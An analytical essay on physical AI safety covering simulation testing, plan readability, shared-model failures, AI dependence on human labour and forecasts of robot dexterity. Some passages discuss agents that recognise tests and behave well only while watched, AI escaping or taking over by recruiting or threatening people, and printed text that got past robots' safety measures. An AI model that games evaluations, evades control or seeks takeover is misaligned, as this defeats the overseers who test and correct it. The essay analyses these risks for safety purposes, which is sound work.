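The premise is that test copies, logs and backups give guarantees in software, but their physical counterparts give only estimates. It comes from the 2026 online essay on open questions in physical AI safety.

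### From guarantees to estimates

An engineer can first try a file-deletion program on a copy of the disk and see exactly which files it removes. A robot can rehearse a grasp only in a simulator or a world model, where the grasp may succeed even though the real one would fail. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes tests in which world models predicted the results of movements by two-armed robots. The comparison models tended to show the robot completing grasps that had failed. According to the paper's fitted line, a controller with a 10% success rate would have appeared to succeed about 18% of the time. The paper's own model removed most of this bias, but its estimates for particular tasks and controllers were still wrong by 7 percentage points on average. The researchers checked the predictions against a physics simulator, so neither figure includes the further gap between that simulator and real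 robots.

Logs have a similar weakness, because a robot's log contains only what its software inferred. If GR00T 2 misses a half-turned screw, its log could list the screw as tight, and an investigator who trusted the log would look for the fault elsewhere. Keeping the raw video helps because someone else can reinterpret it, but a camera doesn't record how tight a screw is.

Whether an action can be undone depends on whether its effects stay inside a system that the operator controls. The effects of software often do, while those of robots rarely do. A user can restore yesterday's version of a document that an AI agent has ruined, but nobody can unshrink a wool jumper that a household robot has washed at 90 degrees. The essay overstates the contrast between software and robots, though, because a robot can put a chair back where it was and an AI agent can't recall a password it has sent to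 a stranger.

The last tool is testing on stored data. A developer can try a new spam filter on last year's email, because the old messages stay the same whatever the filter decides. A recording of a robot stops being useful once the new version does something different. If the old version lifted a mug by its handle and the new one reaches for the rim, the recording can't show whether the mug would slip. Testers then need a simulator or a real robot, and they can't ethically stage the accidents they most want to learn about. An AI agent that uses live websites has a milder form of this problem, since the sites respond to what it does.

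### How well simulated scores predict real ones

Roboticists use the term "sim-to-real gap" for the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and its behaviour on real hardware. The premise becomes weaker as this gap narrows.

Developers have a strong reason to use simulation because real tests take so much labour. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of an earlier robot model in which 2,500 attempts took 100 hours of human work. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails no more than once in 10,000 attempts, a developer needs about 30,000 attempts in a row without a failure. At 25 attempts an hour, that takes 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks. A company could do this, but it would have to start again with each new version, and the result would hold only for conditions like those in the test. Showing with the same confidence that a robot fails no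 more than once in a million attempts would take one person about 60 years of working time.

Conventional simulators, in which engineers specify the objects and the physics, have a mixed record. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five robot models on nine tabletop tasks in three simulators and on a real arm. The simulators' average scores for matching the real-world ranking of the models were between 0.40 and 0.70, where 1 means the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Briefly training the models in the best simulator raised its score to 0.875, though the researchers warn that too much of it can hide a model's weaknesses.

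The simulators also differed in which weaknesses they revealed. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects caused the most trouble. In one simulator, layout changes looked much more damaging than unfamiliar objects, and another had no test with unfamiliar objects. A developer who relied on either could have worked on the wrong problem. These comparisons are rough because they cover only five models, with five real attempts for each combination of model, task and type of change.

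*PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) gives success rates for nine robot models tested on both the real and simulated versions of a benchmark called RoboDojo. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 came first in both and Spirit v1.5 came last in both, but InternVLA-A1 came second on real robots and tied for second-last in simulation. Part of this difference in rankings may come from differences between the real and simulated tasks.

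A simulator does better when engineers build it to match a particular place. For *RobotAgentBench*, Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) photographed and measured a real home, rebuilt it in simulation, and adjusted the physics until recorded robot movements had the same results in both. They then tested three systems in both the real and simulated homes. One was Codex, a coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which controlled the robot by writing programs. The other two were robot models that produce movements directly.

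| System | Five skills, simulated | Five skills, real | Open-ended chores, simulated | Open-ended chores, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 34.2 | 31.9 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 17.8 | 13.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| OpenWAM-Alpha | 8.5 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

The systems ranked in the same order in both homes by their average score over five skills, and those averages were only modestly lower in the real home. Scores for some individual skills fell further. InternVLA-A1.5's score for coping with disturbances, such as someone moving a coffee machine while the robot was filling it, dropped from 42.7 to 30.0 out of 100. A company that sells to thousands of households can't rebuild each home this carefully, so its robots' scores would probably drop more in real homes.

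World models could make simulations easier to create, because they learn from video how scenes change and nobody has to build each room by hand. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) adapted the company's video generator, Veo, to predict what a robot's cameras would see after each movement. They checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. Veo ranked eight versions of a robot model accurately but underestimated how often each one succeeded. The learned simulator in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) instead gave scores slightly higher than those on real robots.

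Later results are stronger. The world model in *RoboWorld* (2026) used 100 hours of computing on a single high-end chip to closely reproduce a real-world ranking of eight robot models. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a world model's predicted success rates for six robot models had a correlation of 0.983 with the real rates. But this world model received each robot's full sequence of movements in advance, so the test did not show how a robot would react to a mistake in the predicted images.

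These studies give good reason to use world models to compare robots, but an overseer has the harder task of estimating how often a particular robot will hurt someone. A simulator whose success rates are off by several percentage points can still show which of two robots is better, but it can't show that either fails less than once in 10,000 attempts.

Choromanski and colleagues also tested for danger directly by editing images to create hazardous scenes and using the world model to predict what the robot would do. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still inside. The team then set up both scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things. This is some of the best evidence against the premise, because the team found real dangers in simulation without putting anyone at risk.

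The examples don't show how many dangers the simulation missed. Each prediction also covered only eight seconds, and the model had trouble with small objects and contact. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. A test this short could catch a robot reaching towards a hand, but not one that blocks a fire extinguisher over three weeks.

Longer predictions are harder to trust. Ma and colleagues studied seven world models using 324,000 predicted segments, joined into episodes of about 20 to 30 segments. Human judges scored whether the predicted outcome was right separately from whether the video looked right. The reliability of a test depended most on whether the prediction stayed faithful to the robot's movements over a long run. Realistic images mattered less, so a tester who judges a world model by how convincing it looks may choose a bad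 one.

The essay supports its case with a 2026 evaluation of world models that it attributes to AMI Labs. It appears to mean *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists LeCun as an author under New York University and gives no AMI Labs affiliation for anyone. In its main test, a planner used a world model to push a T-shaped block into place in simulation. Changing the background colour cut the success rate from 50.8% to 6% with two of the three world models. Prediction errors were about as large in successful attempts as in failed ones, so an operator couldn't have used a large error as a warning.

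This is clear evidence of brittleness, but only in small research models working on one simulated task. DeepMind's much larger model handled background changes better, and correctly predicted that they would hurt a robot's performance more than stray toys on the table would. World models may therefore become less brittle as they get larger.

A Stanford HAI brief, which found no benchmark adequate for safety-critical uses, describes how testing a system in the same world model it was trained in can hide that model's errors. Greater realism won't necessarily solve this. If a world model understates how easily cars skid in the rain, a car trained in it may learn to drive too fast and will still score well when developers test it there. The best simulator for a particular vehicle is often the manufacturer's own, because it depends on private details of the sensors and known faults. A city buying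 a self-driving shuttle may then be unable to tell a sound vehicle from one that does well only in conditions the manufacturer chose.

### What an overseer can read

If a robot's plan includes the sentence "put the pan of hot oil on the floor", a parent can reject it. A planner like V-JEPA 2 produces latent states instead of sentences. The numbers in those states aren't labeled "hot" or "child", so an overseer who read them would find nothing to approve or reject.

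The movements themselves are easier to check. A separate program can block any that are too fast or that enter a forbidden area, although it can't detect from them that the pan is hot. World action models such as GR00T 2 also produce a video of the predicted outcome, which a person can understand. But the predictions come several times a second, too fast for anyone to review, and a video may show a grasp succeeding when it would fail in reality.

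AI agents that write instructions or code give people much more to read. Mao and colleagues compared several designs in their simulated households. The agent in the table is Codex with GPT-6 Astra, and its learned model is InternVLA-A1.5.

| Design | Five skills | Open-ended chores | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best learned model on each measure | 18.0 | 2.0 | Only the task it received |
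| Agent instructs a learned model | 26.4 | 9.1 | The instructions |
| Agent writes all the control code | 31.0 | 8.4 | The code |
| Agent writes the code and improves its tools over ten rounds | 42.3 | 10.8 | The code and each change |
| Agent writes code and calls a learned model for some movements | 48.5 | 15.4 | The code, but not how the learned model moves |

The strongest current systems plan in a form that people can read. On Nvidia's RoboLab leaderboard, for example, an agent built on a language model easily beat the best vision-language-action model. Robots that plan in latent states, such as RoboJEPA's, remain well behind, so the worry about unreadable plans is mostly about what would happen if LeCun's approach succeeded.

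But part of the best design is unreadable. The agent's code moves the gripper near an object, and then a learned model takes over to grasp it, which is when a glass is most likely to break. Without the learned model, the agent scored 17.5 points lower, though the agent that improved its own tools over ten rounds came within about six points of the best design. Robots that run entirely on readable code may therefore be realistic, at least for some jobs. The gap could widen again if the best design also had ten rounds to improve.

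Even when an overseer can read the plan, the learned model may not do what the agent's instruction says. π0.5, for example, failed whenever researchers told it to lift an object. Learned models may also perform better with vaguer instructions, which give an overseer less information. In a small sample, Mao and colleagues found that the agent that helped the learned models most, which ran Google's Gemini 4 Argon, gave them shorter instructions with less detail about how to move. Short instructions may be easier for a robot model to follow.

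Even an accurate plan may leave out what matters. In the storeroom example, "Stack the boxes in front of the cupboard" accurately describes the second week but omits the fire extinguisher.

### Agents that recognise a test

Everything so far assumes that a robot behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Science, 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell question that assumption for long-term planning agents, which choose plans according to how well they expect each to serve a goal over a long period. They argue that nobody can test a sufficiently capable agent of this kind both safely and informatively.

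The argument is that such an agent may be able to work out that people will shut it down or change it if it misbehaves in a test. If testers give it a real opportunity to escape human control, a dangerous agent may take it, and the test itself would cause the disaster. If they withhold the opportunity, the agent may recognise that it has nothing to gain by misbehaving yet, and its good behaviour will reveal little about what it would do later.

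The second half of this argument depends on how well the agent can recognise a test. Suppose that a share d of agents are dangerous, that all safe agents pass, and that a dangerous agent sees through the test and behaves well with probability s. After an agent passes, the chance that it is dangerous is:

P(dangerous | passed) = d × s / (d × s + 1 − d)

If one agent in ten is dangerous and s is 20%, passing the test lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 2%. If s is 95%, passing lowers it only to 9.5%, and the test was hardly worth running. The argument is therefore strongest for agents that almost never mistake a test for a real situation.

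Alt and colleagues expect advanced robot models to learn to recognise simulations, because language models can already sometimes detect evaluations. A simulated kitchen may look and feel simulated. This is one reason they want to test real robots from the start.

The argument leaves out an advantage of physical tests, which could be both safe and informative for harms that affect one room. Testers can put a robot in an ordinary kitchen with a realistic dummy in place of a child. If the robot can't tell the difference, it has what looks like a real opportunity to cause an injury, but nobody gets hurt. Testers would also need to clear its memory between sessions, or it might recognise the kitchen. Nobody can build a convincing dummy of a power grid or a city's robot fleet, so the argument remains much stronger for large-scale harm.

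Another assumption is that testers can only watch what an agent does. If they could read its intentions from its internal workings, it could no longer fool them by behaving well. Readable code helps a little because testers may spot a harmful plan in it, but an agent capable of faking good behaviour might also write innocent-looking code. For latent planners, researchers would first need reliable ways to interpret the numbers that encode their plans.

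This argument concerns agents that developers hope to build, not the robots of 2026, which mostly fail at open-ended chores and have not shown that they can plan over weeks. It still explains why good results from testing today's robots may not carry over to more capable ones.

### One model in many machines

If one robot misreads a road sign, others that run the same model may misread it too because they share the same weights, whereas delivery drivers usually don't repeat each other's mistakes. Alt and colleagues cite trials in which text on posters and bags got past robots' safety measures. Anyone who found wording that worked on one robot could print it on many posters to target others that run the same model.

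Suppose a company has 10,000 robots, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of making a certain dangerous mistake on a given day. If the mistakes are independent, about one robot makes it each day. If they all have the same trigger, such as a date that the software mishandles, nothing happens for about 27 years on average, and then all 10,000 robots make the mistake at once. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but with a shared trigger the company gets no early warning from isolated mistakes, and so many at once could overwhelm the emergency services.

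Shared weights alone don't support the essay's claim that they make total risk grow faster than the fleet, since twice as many robots would make twice as many mistakes on a day when a shared flaw shows up. The claim could still be true if each mistake does more harm the more mistakes there are at once, for example because every ambulance is already busy.

Most triggers won't reach every robot on the same day. A new type of stove, for example, spreads from house to house over months. Robots with different memories may also respond differently. The shared model is then an advantage, because a single correction can protect every robot. If five robots a day encounter the new stove and the company takes ten days to fix the problem, about 50 robots in a fleet of 10,000 make the mistake.

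The correction has to reach the robots, though. Alt and colleagues warn that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet may require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection avoids the visits, but it raises privacy concerns and gives attackers a way in. It can also quickly spread a faulty update to every robot. Companies can limit that danger by updating a few robots first, but this leaves the rest unprotected for longer.

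### What would change the writers' minds

The essay lists several findings that would weaken its case. One is safety training that holds up in unfamiliar conditions and under deliberate attack, which would make separate safeguards around the model less necessary. Another is a method of certifying learned controllers as rigorously as conventional machines. A third is a robot that can judge from its senses alone when an act is harmful. In cardiopulmonary resuscitation, for example, breaking someone's ribs can be the right thing to do, although the same force would be a crime in other circumstances. The essay also says that more cases of robots failing unnoticed, or of attacks that work on many different models, would strengthen its argument.

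The finding most relevant to testing would be that a simulator can reliably predict whether a robot will act safely on real hardware. Researchers could check this by running the same robots through hundreds of hazardous scenes, both in simulation and physically with props, and counting the dangerous acts that happened only on the real machines. If that number stayed close to zero across many kinds of home, rehearsing a robot's short tasks in simulation would be nearly as dependable as rehearsing software.

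## AI's dependence on human labour

If tests fail to reveal that an AI system is dangerous, people still have a cruder protection, because AI can't run without their labour. People mine the quartz for computer chips, staff the chip factories, keep the power stations going and replace broken servers. An AI that killed most of these workers would soon stop running, and the workers could stop work if they saw it doing something terrible. The argument's fourth premise is that this protection will disappear as machines take over the work.

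AI's dependence on human labour gives people only limited protection, even now. The prospect of shutting itself down deters an AI only if its goals require it to keep running. Refusing to work helps people only if they notice the danger, act together and can manage without the AI.

### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) sets a strict test for self-sufficiency. If every human suddenly died, a population of AI systems and the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support it would have to be able to keep making copies of itself indefinitely. Machines would have to repair the buildings and generators, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power plants. Eventually they would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran out.

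The definition depends on what machines do as well as what they could do. If AI could run a power station through robots but people still ran it, the robots might not be there when the people disappeared. Cotra doubts that this gap between what AI could do and what it does would last more than a couple of years in the AI industry, because companies would rush to automate.

Cotra treats AI self-sufficiency, the ability to keep running without human labour, as a requirement for human extinction, because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy itself. She and Lee discuss self-sufficiency as a late milestone in their debate, and she expects weaker milestones to be more useful for policy. AI could take control while still relying on people to run its servers, much as a dictator rules while relying on farmers for food.

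In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three milestones of varying strength by what would happen to a sector of the economy if its people or its machines vanished.

| Milestone | What it means |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Without people, output falls but no longer stops |
| Parity | Losing the AI would cut output more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | Removing the people would raise output |

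Farming has not reached adequacy, because tractors do no work without people. Chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner adds nothing to a chess computer. Cotra applies these milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes everything from chip factories to power plants.

Adequacy in AI production is the threshold that matters most for people's power to stop AI. Until AI reaches it, a complete walkout by human workers would eventually halt AI, but afterwards a walkout would only slow it down. People might not know when AI had reached this threshold. Cotra notes that nobody would hand research over to AI that could only barely manage it alone, so it would be hard to discover that AI had this ability. The same is probably true of running a chip factory.

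### Counting the people AI needs

Cotra also suggests that counting the people needed to sustain the current AI population could show whether the dependence is shrinking. She guesses that the number today is in the tens of millions. She would like someone to replace this guess by mapping what people and robots each do across the whole supply chain, and then to track the number over time.

An AI could hardly recruit tens of millions of people without anyone noticing. Cotra argues that if it needed only thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing defectors or people acting under threat could be enough.

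Whether workers can stop a job by refusing to do it also depends on how many people are able to do it. If M people can do a job and AI needs N of them, a refusal stops the job only if more than M − N people take part. For example, if a chip factory needs 1,000 trained workers and 1,200 are available, more than 200 must refuse to stop the work.

| Situation | Able to do the work (M) | Needed (N) | Refusals that stop the work |
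|---|---|---|---|
| Only trained workers can run the factory | 1,200 | 1,000 | 201 |
| Robots take over most of the jobs | 1,200 | 100 | 1,101 |
| AI can guide untrained people through the jobs | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,001 |

Cotra's measure would reflect the robots in the second row but not the change in the third, where AI needs as many people as before but can easily replace any one of them.

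### Scattered jobs and unwritten knowledge

Lee, who expects self-sufficiency much later than Cotra if it comes at all, doesn't believe that a few thousand people could sustain an AI civilisation. Someone has to climb telephone poles, crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables and deal with problems at a particular mine in Chile. These jobs are scattered around the world, so a group of helpers in one place couldn't do them all.

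He also expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, because a cheap specialised robot with a human helper often makes more sense than a humanoid. This could leave the number of workers unchanged. If machines did 99% of the work on each chip and output grew a hundredfold, the chip industry would still need as many people as it does today.

Cotra answers that general-purpose robots will learn the remaining jobs at around the same time. She compares them to language models, which learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions together because developers trained them on a broad range of text. Whether this comparison holds depends on how quickly robots acquire physical skill.

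Lee's other objection concerns tacit knowledge, which people pick up on the job and never write down. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

Cotra replies that AI companies already want more chips than the factories can make, which gives them a reason to train AI on what these specialists know. A capable enough AI might also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but he is less sure that replacing the workers would make an existing factory much faster.

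His example is most persuasive for a sudden break, in which the specialists disappear before anyone records what they know. A company that automated its factory gradually would have years to film its specialists and could train AI on the footage, much as Nvidia trained GR00T 2 on video of people at work. The footage may not show why a technician turned a dial, but the company could still ask the technician.

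Lee also says that if AI needed only a thousand human bodies, it could get by with humanoid robots that broke down every week, as long as it kept repairing or replacing them. The stage that worries Cotra might then last only a short time before AI needed nobody, which would make dependence on a few thousand people less useful as a warning sign.

### AI as the boss

AI might not need better robots to start speeding up physical production. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, describes how this could happen in three stages, starting with AI-directed human labour and followed by autonomous robot factories and microscopic machines. In the first stage, workers would carry phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, and AI would watch what they did and advise them as they worked. It would also coordinate many people on one project and adjust the plan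 as the work progressed. Forethought expects this stage to come first because it requires better reasoning but not better robots.

The note estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold. It multiplies a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office workers who move into manual jobs. These are rough guesses. The tripling, for example, is based on the gap between average firms and the best ones, but some of that gap may come from better machinery, which advice can't provide.

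Lee accepts much of this. He thinks AI could run a society of people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, although he thinks this would involve tens of millions of people and hopes they wouldn't put up with it. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an older Cold Takes essay by Holden Karnofsky, argues that an AI without a body could win human allies through payment, deception or threats. Those allies could then rent servers for it in their own names, which would make it harder to know which servers to unplug.

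In 2026, AI systems began to hire and manage people for physical work. The startup Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco, with instructions to make a profit. The founders believe that AI managers are coming anyway and want to study them under close monitoring, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna advertised jobs, interviewed about 20 people with its camera off and hired two. The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?* reports that some applicants didn't realise they were talking to an AI, and that people helped with the lease and permits.

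Luna also recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Stan (2026) explains in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that staff at Andon Labs had to tell Luna to look up its own rules, and that they reviewed the recommendation before carrying it out. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes a separate program that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the staff when Luna breaks them.

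Neither Luna nor Mona, the agent that runs Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, has managed its business well. After five months, Luna's shop had taken in about $20,000 and owed roughly the same amount for the AI alone, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café was still making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café earned. Recruiting people was one of the easier parts. When the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers without help, according to Fortune (2026).

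RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise jobs to anyone. An agent helping to run a convention detected that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more, according to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for paid manual labor tasks*. By December the site listed more than 787,000 worker profiles, but a profile shows only that someone signed up.

How much of the demand comes from AI is unclear. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 listings from February and found that about a third had come through software channels, which people can also use. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, audited 779 listings from the end of May. Nearly half required physical action, but only 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the employer, and those came from 20 account names.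 More than half of the 779 had been cancelled by the time of the audit, and two rival sites were almost empty. The site therefore shows that an AI can hire a stranger for a physical job, but it probably doesn't show that many AIs do.

Larger companies have put AI between managers and workers without making it the employer. Burger King has tested an AI voice called Patty in the headsets of staff at 500 US restaurants. It explains recipes and alerts managers when supplies run low, according to Durbin (2026) in *Burger King tests AI headsets that will know if employees say ‘welcome’*. This is the closest real example of the earpieces that Cotra and Lee discuss, but the workers mostly ask Patty questions and still answer to a human manager. Many Domino's drivers are less able to disagree with the software. An app scores their trips out of 100, drivers are reprimanded for scores below 85, and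 repeated low scores can lock them out of the app and so out of the job, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons*.

### Whether workers would refuse

Workers at Andon Labs' businesses have caught some of the AIs' mistakes. One AI, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). In San Francisco, another AI, Luna, didn't reliably follow employment rules unless the workers made sure it did, and etailment reports that Andon Labs had to step in several times.

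But these workers were in a good position to object. They knew their boss was an AI, they could see what was wrong with its instructions, and Andon Labs guaranteed their pay. The company says that, for now, nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

Someone who takes a job through RentAHuman has much less information to judge it by. Mehta and Deshkumar found that the site labelled the employer as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all of those that came through software. Workers see the task but not its purpose. If an AI divided a harmful project into a delivery, a photograph and an hour of assembly work, three people might each do an ordinary job with no reason to refuse. A program that screened every listing could catch some abuses that individual workers would miss. Mehta and Deshkumar tried simple screening rules, which flagged 17% of the listings with only one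 false alarm.

An AI may find someone to carry out a plainly wrong request even if most people would refuse. Suppose 95% would refuse. If the AI needs one particular engineer, it has a 5% chance of success. If anyone will do and it asks 100 people, the chance that at least one agrees is more than 99%. Asking widely is risky for the AI, because on average 19 people would refuse before one agreed, and any of them could go to the police.

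Gemini allegedly sent a man to Miami airport, and he left only because the truck he expected never came. His case gives little reason to rely on people refusing an AI's instructions.

### Losing the skill to take over

People could also lose their leverage without any AI trying to take it. Alt and colleagues argue that once machines do most of the physical work in a sector, companies redesign the workplace around them, as some warehouses and ports already have. Workers then lose the practical understanding needed to do the job, maintain the equipment or even control it. Researchers have long called this one of the "ironies of automation", because the people who are supposed to step in when a machine fails no longer get the practice they need.

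If a port has 200 people who can run it by hand, loses 5% of them each year and trains no replacements, fewer than half will remain after 14 years. The port could train new crane drivers, but they would be little use if it had removed the crane cabs and moved the containers too close together for people to walk between them. Alt and colleagues compare this to cities that spent decades building for cars and now struggle to change back.

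AI may still need people to repair its servers, but if people also need AI to unload their food, a walkout by repair workers would hurt people too, perhaps before it hurt the AI. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the commentator Zvi expects people to hand over power gradually and voluntarily until AI controls the future. He thinks this could happen even if every AI did what its user wanted, because each user would have good reasons to delegate a bit more.

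The port could automate and still preserve its staff's skills by keeping one berth that people operate by hand and rotating staff through it. But this would cost money every year, and a competitor that didn't do it would be cheaper.

### Orders that nobody can refuse

The need for human labour has been a check on governments for much longer than on machines. A leader who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers to cooperate, and some may refuse. Alt and colleagues argue that with enough military automation, the number of people who have to agree to a coup could fall from thousands to a few at the top. This danger exists even if AI is obedient, since robots that followed every order would be ideal for carrying out a coup.

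Soldiers have often obeyed terrible orders, so their ability to refuse was never a dependable check. An automated army would still need mechanics and fuel suppliers, at least for a while. But a mechanic servicing a drone doesn't know what it will later be ordered to do, while a soldier facing a crowd understands the order he is given. Automation can therefore remove the people best placed to refuse long before it replaces everyone an army depends on. Cotra expects that by the time AI production reaches supremacy, every country will rely on a fully automated military and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

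### Labour as a form of oversight

Dependence on human labour probably does not count as oversight. A strike can stop an AI system, but stopping it is only one part of oversight. An electrician at a data centre usually knows nothing about what the AI there is doing and has no way to correct it.

A strike can also be slow to take effect. If every chip factory closed tomorrow, the chips already in data centres would keep working for years. A walkout at the power stations would take effect much sooner, but it would also cut off homes and hospitals. A few people with access to a data centre's main switch could shut down the AI with less damage. Their power comes from that access, whether or not the AI needs their labour.

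The tens of millions of people in Cotra's estimate also have no way to decide together whether to stop working. They work for thousands of companies in many countries, and most would lose their wages if they stopped. Some might disagree about whether the AI was dangerous, particularly if it was paying them well.

Still, unlike most safeguards, the need for human labour already exists and doesn't depend on anyone understanding how the AI works. But deliberately preserving it would be a strange policy, because governments would have to keep people in jobs that machines could do, including some of the dangerous and repetitive ones that Alt and colleagues hope robots will take over. Workers in jobs such as mining would probably question why they still had to do them.

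## How soon robots will have the skill

Robots can't replace the people AI depends on until they can do those people's work. Forecasts of when that will happen range from a few years to never, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. A useful warehouse robot, a robot hand as skilled as a person's and a set of machines that could do all physical labour may arrive decades apart.

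### What forecasters are dating

Forecasts of AI progress can differ by half a century depending on how the question is worded. In December 2024, the research project AI Impacts surveyed people who had published in leading AI venues. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the survey asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and AI Impacts says it is unclear why they are so far apart.

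The forecast date for automating every occupation also keeps changing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives it as 2164 in one round of the survey and 2116 in the next, a year later. Over three rounds the date has moved 66 years earlier, which is better evidence of changing opinion than of when machines will be ready. In the latest round, 1,580 people responded, about 8% of those invited, and they were AI researchers in general rather than roboticists.

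People closer to robots have other biases. *The Pragmatic Robotics Boom* (Healy, 2026) reports a survey of 135 founders, operators, academics and investors by the investment firm Cathay Innovation, which says the sample is not representative. Jensen Huang, quoted in Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*, heads Nvidia, which sells chips to robot makers. Rodney Brooks, who argues against the current enthusiasm for humanoids in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, has a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave his forecast in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). Robert Playter of Boston Dynamics gave his in McKinsey's *From demos to deployment scaling robots means scaling trust*.

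| Event | Date given | Probability | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose humanoids | "A few years" from March 2025 | Not given | Huang |
| Boston Dynamics' robots deployed in factories | About 2028 | Not given | Playter |
| Mass adoption of industrial robots | About 2030 | Not given | Practitioners surveyed by Healy |
| Mass adoption of consumer robots | About 2035 | Not given | Practitioners surveyed by Healy |
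| Home robots | At least six years away | Not given | Benjie Holson |
| First profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity | After September 2035 | Not given | Brooks |
| Humanoid surgeons and butlers | After September 2035 | Not given | Goldberg |
| AI and machines that sustain themselves without people | Within 10 years | Over 50% | Cotra |
| The same | Within 20 years | Under 10% | Lee |
| The same | Within 50 years | 50% | Lee |
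| Machines do every task better and more cheaply | By 2042 | 50% | AI researchers |
| Machines can do every occupation | By 2098 | 50% | AI researchers |

Several of these forecasts could be right at once. Factories could fill with robot arms by 2030 while humanoids stay as clumsy as Brooks expects. But Cotra and Lee contradict each other because they give different dates for the same event, and Lee also sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. People writing safety rules for household robots don't need to settle that dispute, since robots could be common in homes long before machines can run a chip factory alone.

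### Touch

Brooks begins his case for slow progress with the fingertips. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In a video from Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long, even though she can still see the match and feel forces in the rest of her hand.

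Brooks doubts that machines can learn this kind of skill by watching. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because people had already found good ways to capture what mattered in each. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch. Tesla and Figure, two of the best-known humanoid makers, were relying on video of people at work, which doesn't record touch.

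Scott Kuindersma, a former Boston Dynamics roboticist, says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that a robot writing on a whiteboard has to give way when it presses toward the board but stay stiff as it moves along the surface, or it will crush the tip of the pen. A video shows where the pen went but not how hard it pressed. Most current robot models learn only positions. Moving slowly is one way to get by without controlling force, because small errors then do little damage, and this is part of why robots take so long over delicate jobs.

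Recent results have weakened the argument from touch, at least for some tasks. Robots have unlocked a door, assembled toys and plugged in network cables without a sense of touch. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, says her team was surprised by how much it could do with position data alone. Rivière and Denain report that the Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to fit connectors into battery packs, and claims they work at human speed with 99% reliability. The connectors are on flexible cables, which twist and sag and are hard for robots to handle. If those robots pay for themselves, Brooks's forecast about the first profitable humanoid has already proved wrong.

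Robots may also manage with a different kind of touch. Self-driving cars supplement cameras with lidar and radar, and a robot hand could combine pressure sensors with infrared. In many newer robots, a motor's electric current is closely related to how hard it pushes, so the motor doubles as a force sensor. MIT researchers have attached a robot hand to a glove so that a person can control its fingers while the system records its touch data.

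Parada and Kuindersma still expect all-purpose dexterity to require more than positions. The difficulty of touch is therefore a good reason to doubt that robots will soon match people at everything, but it need not stop them from being useful soon.

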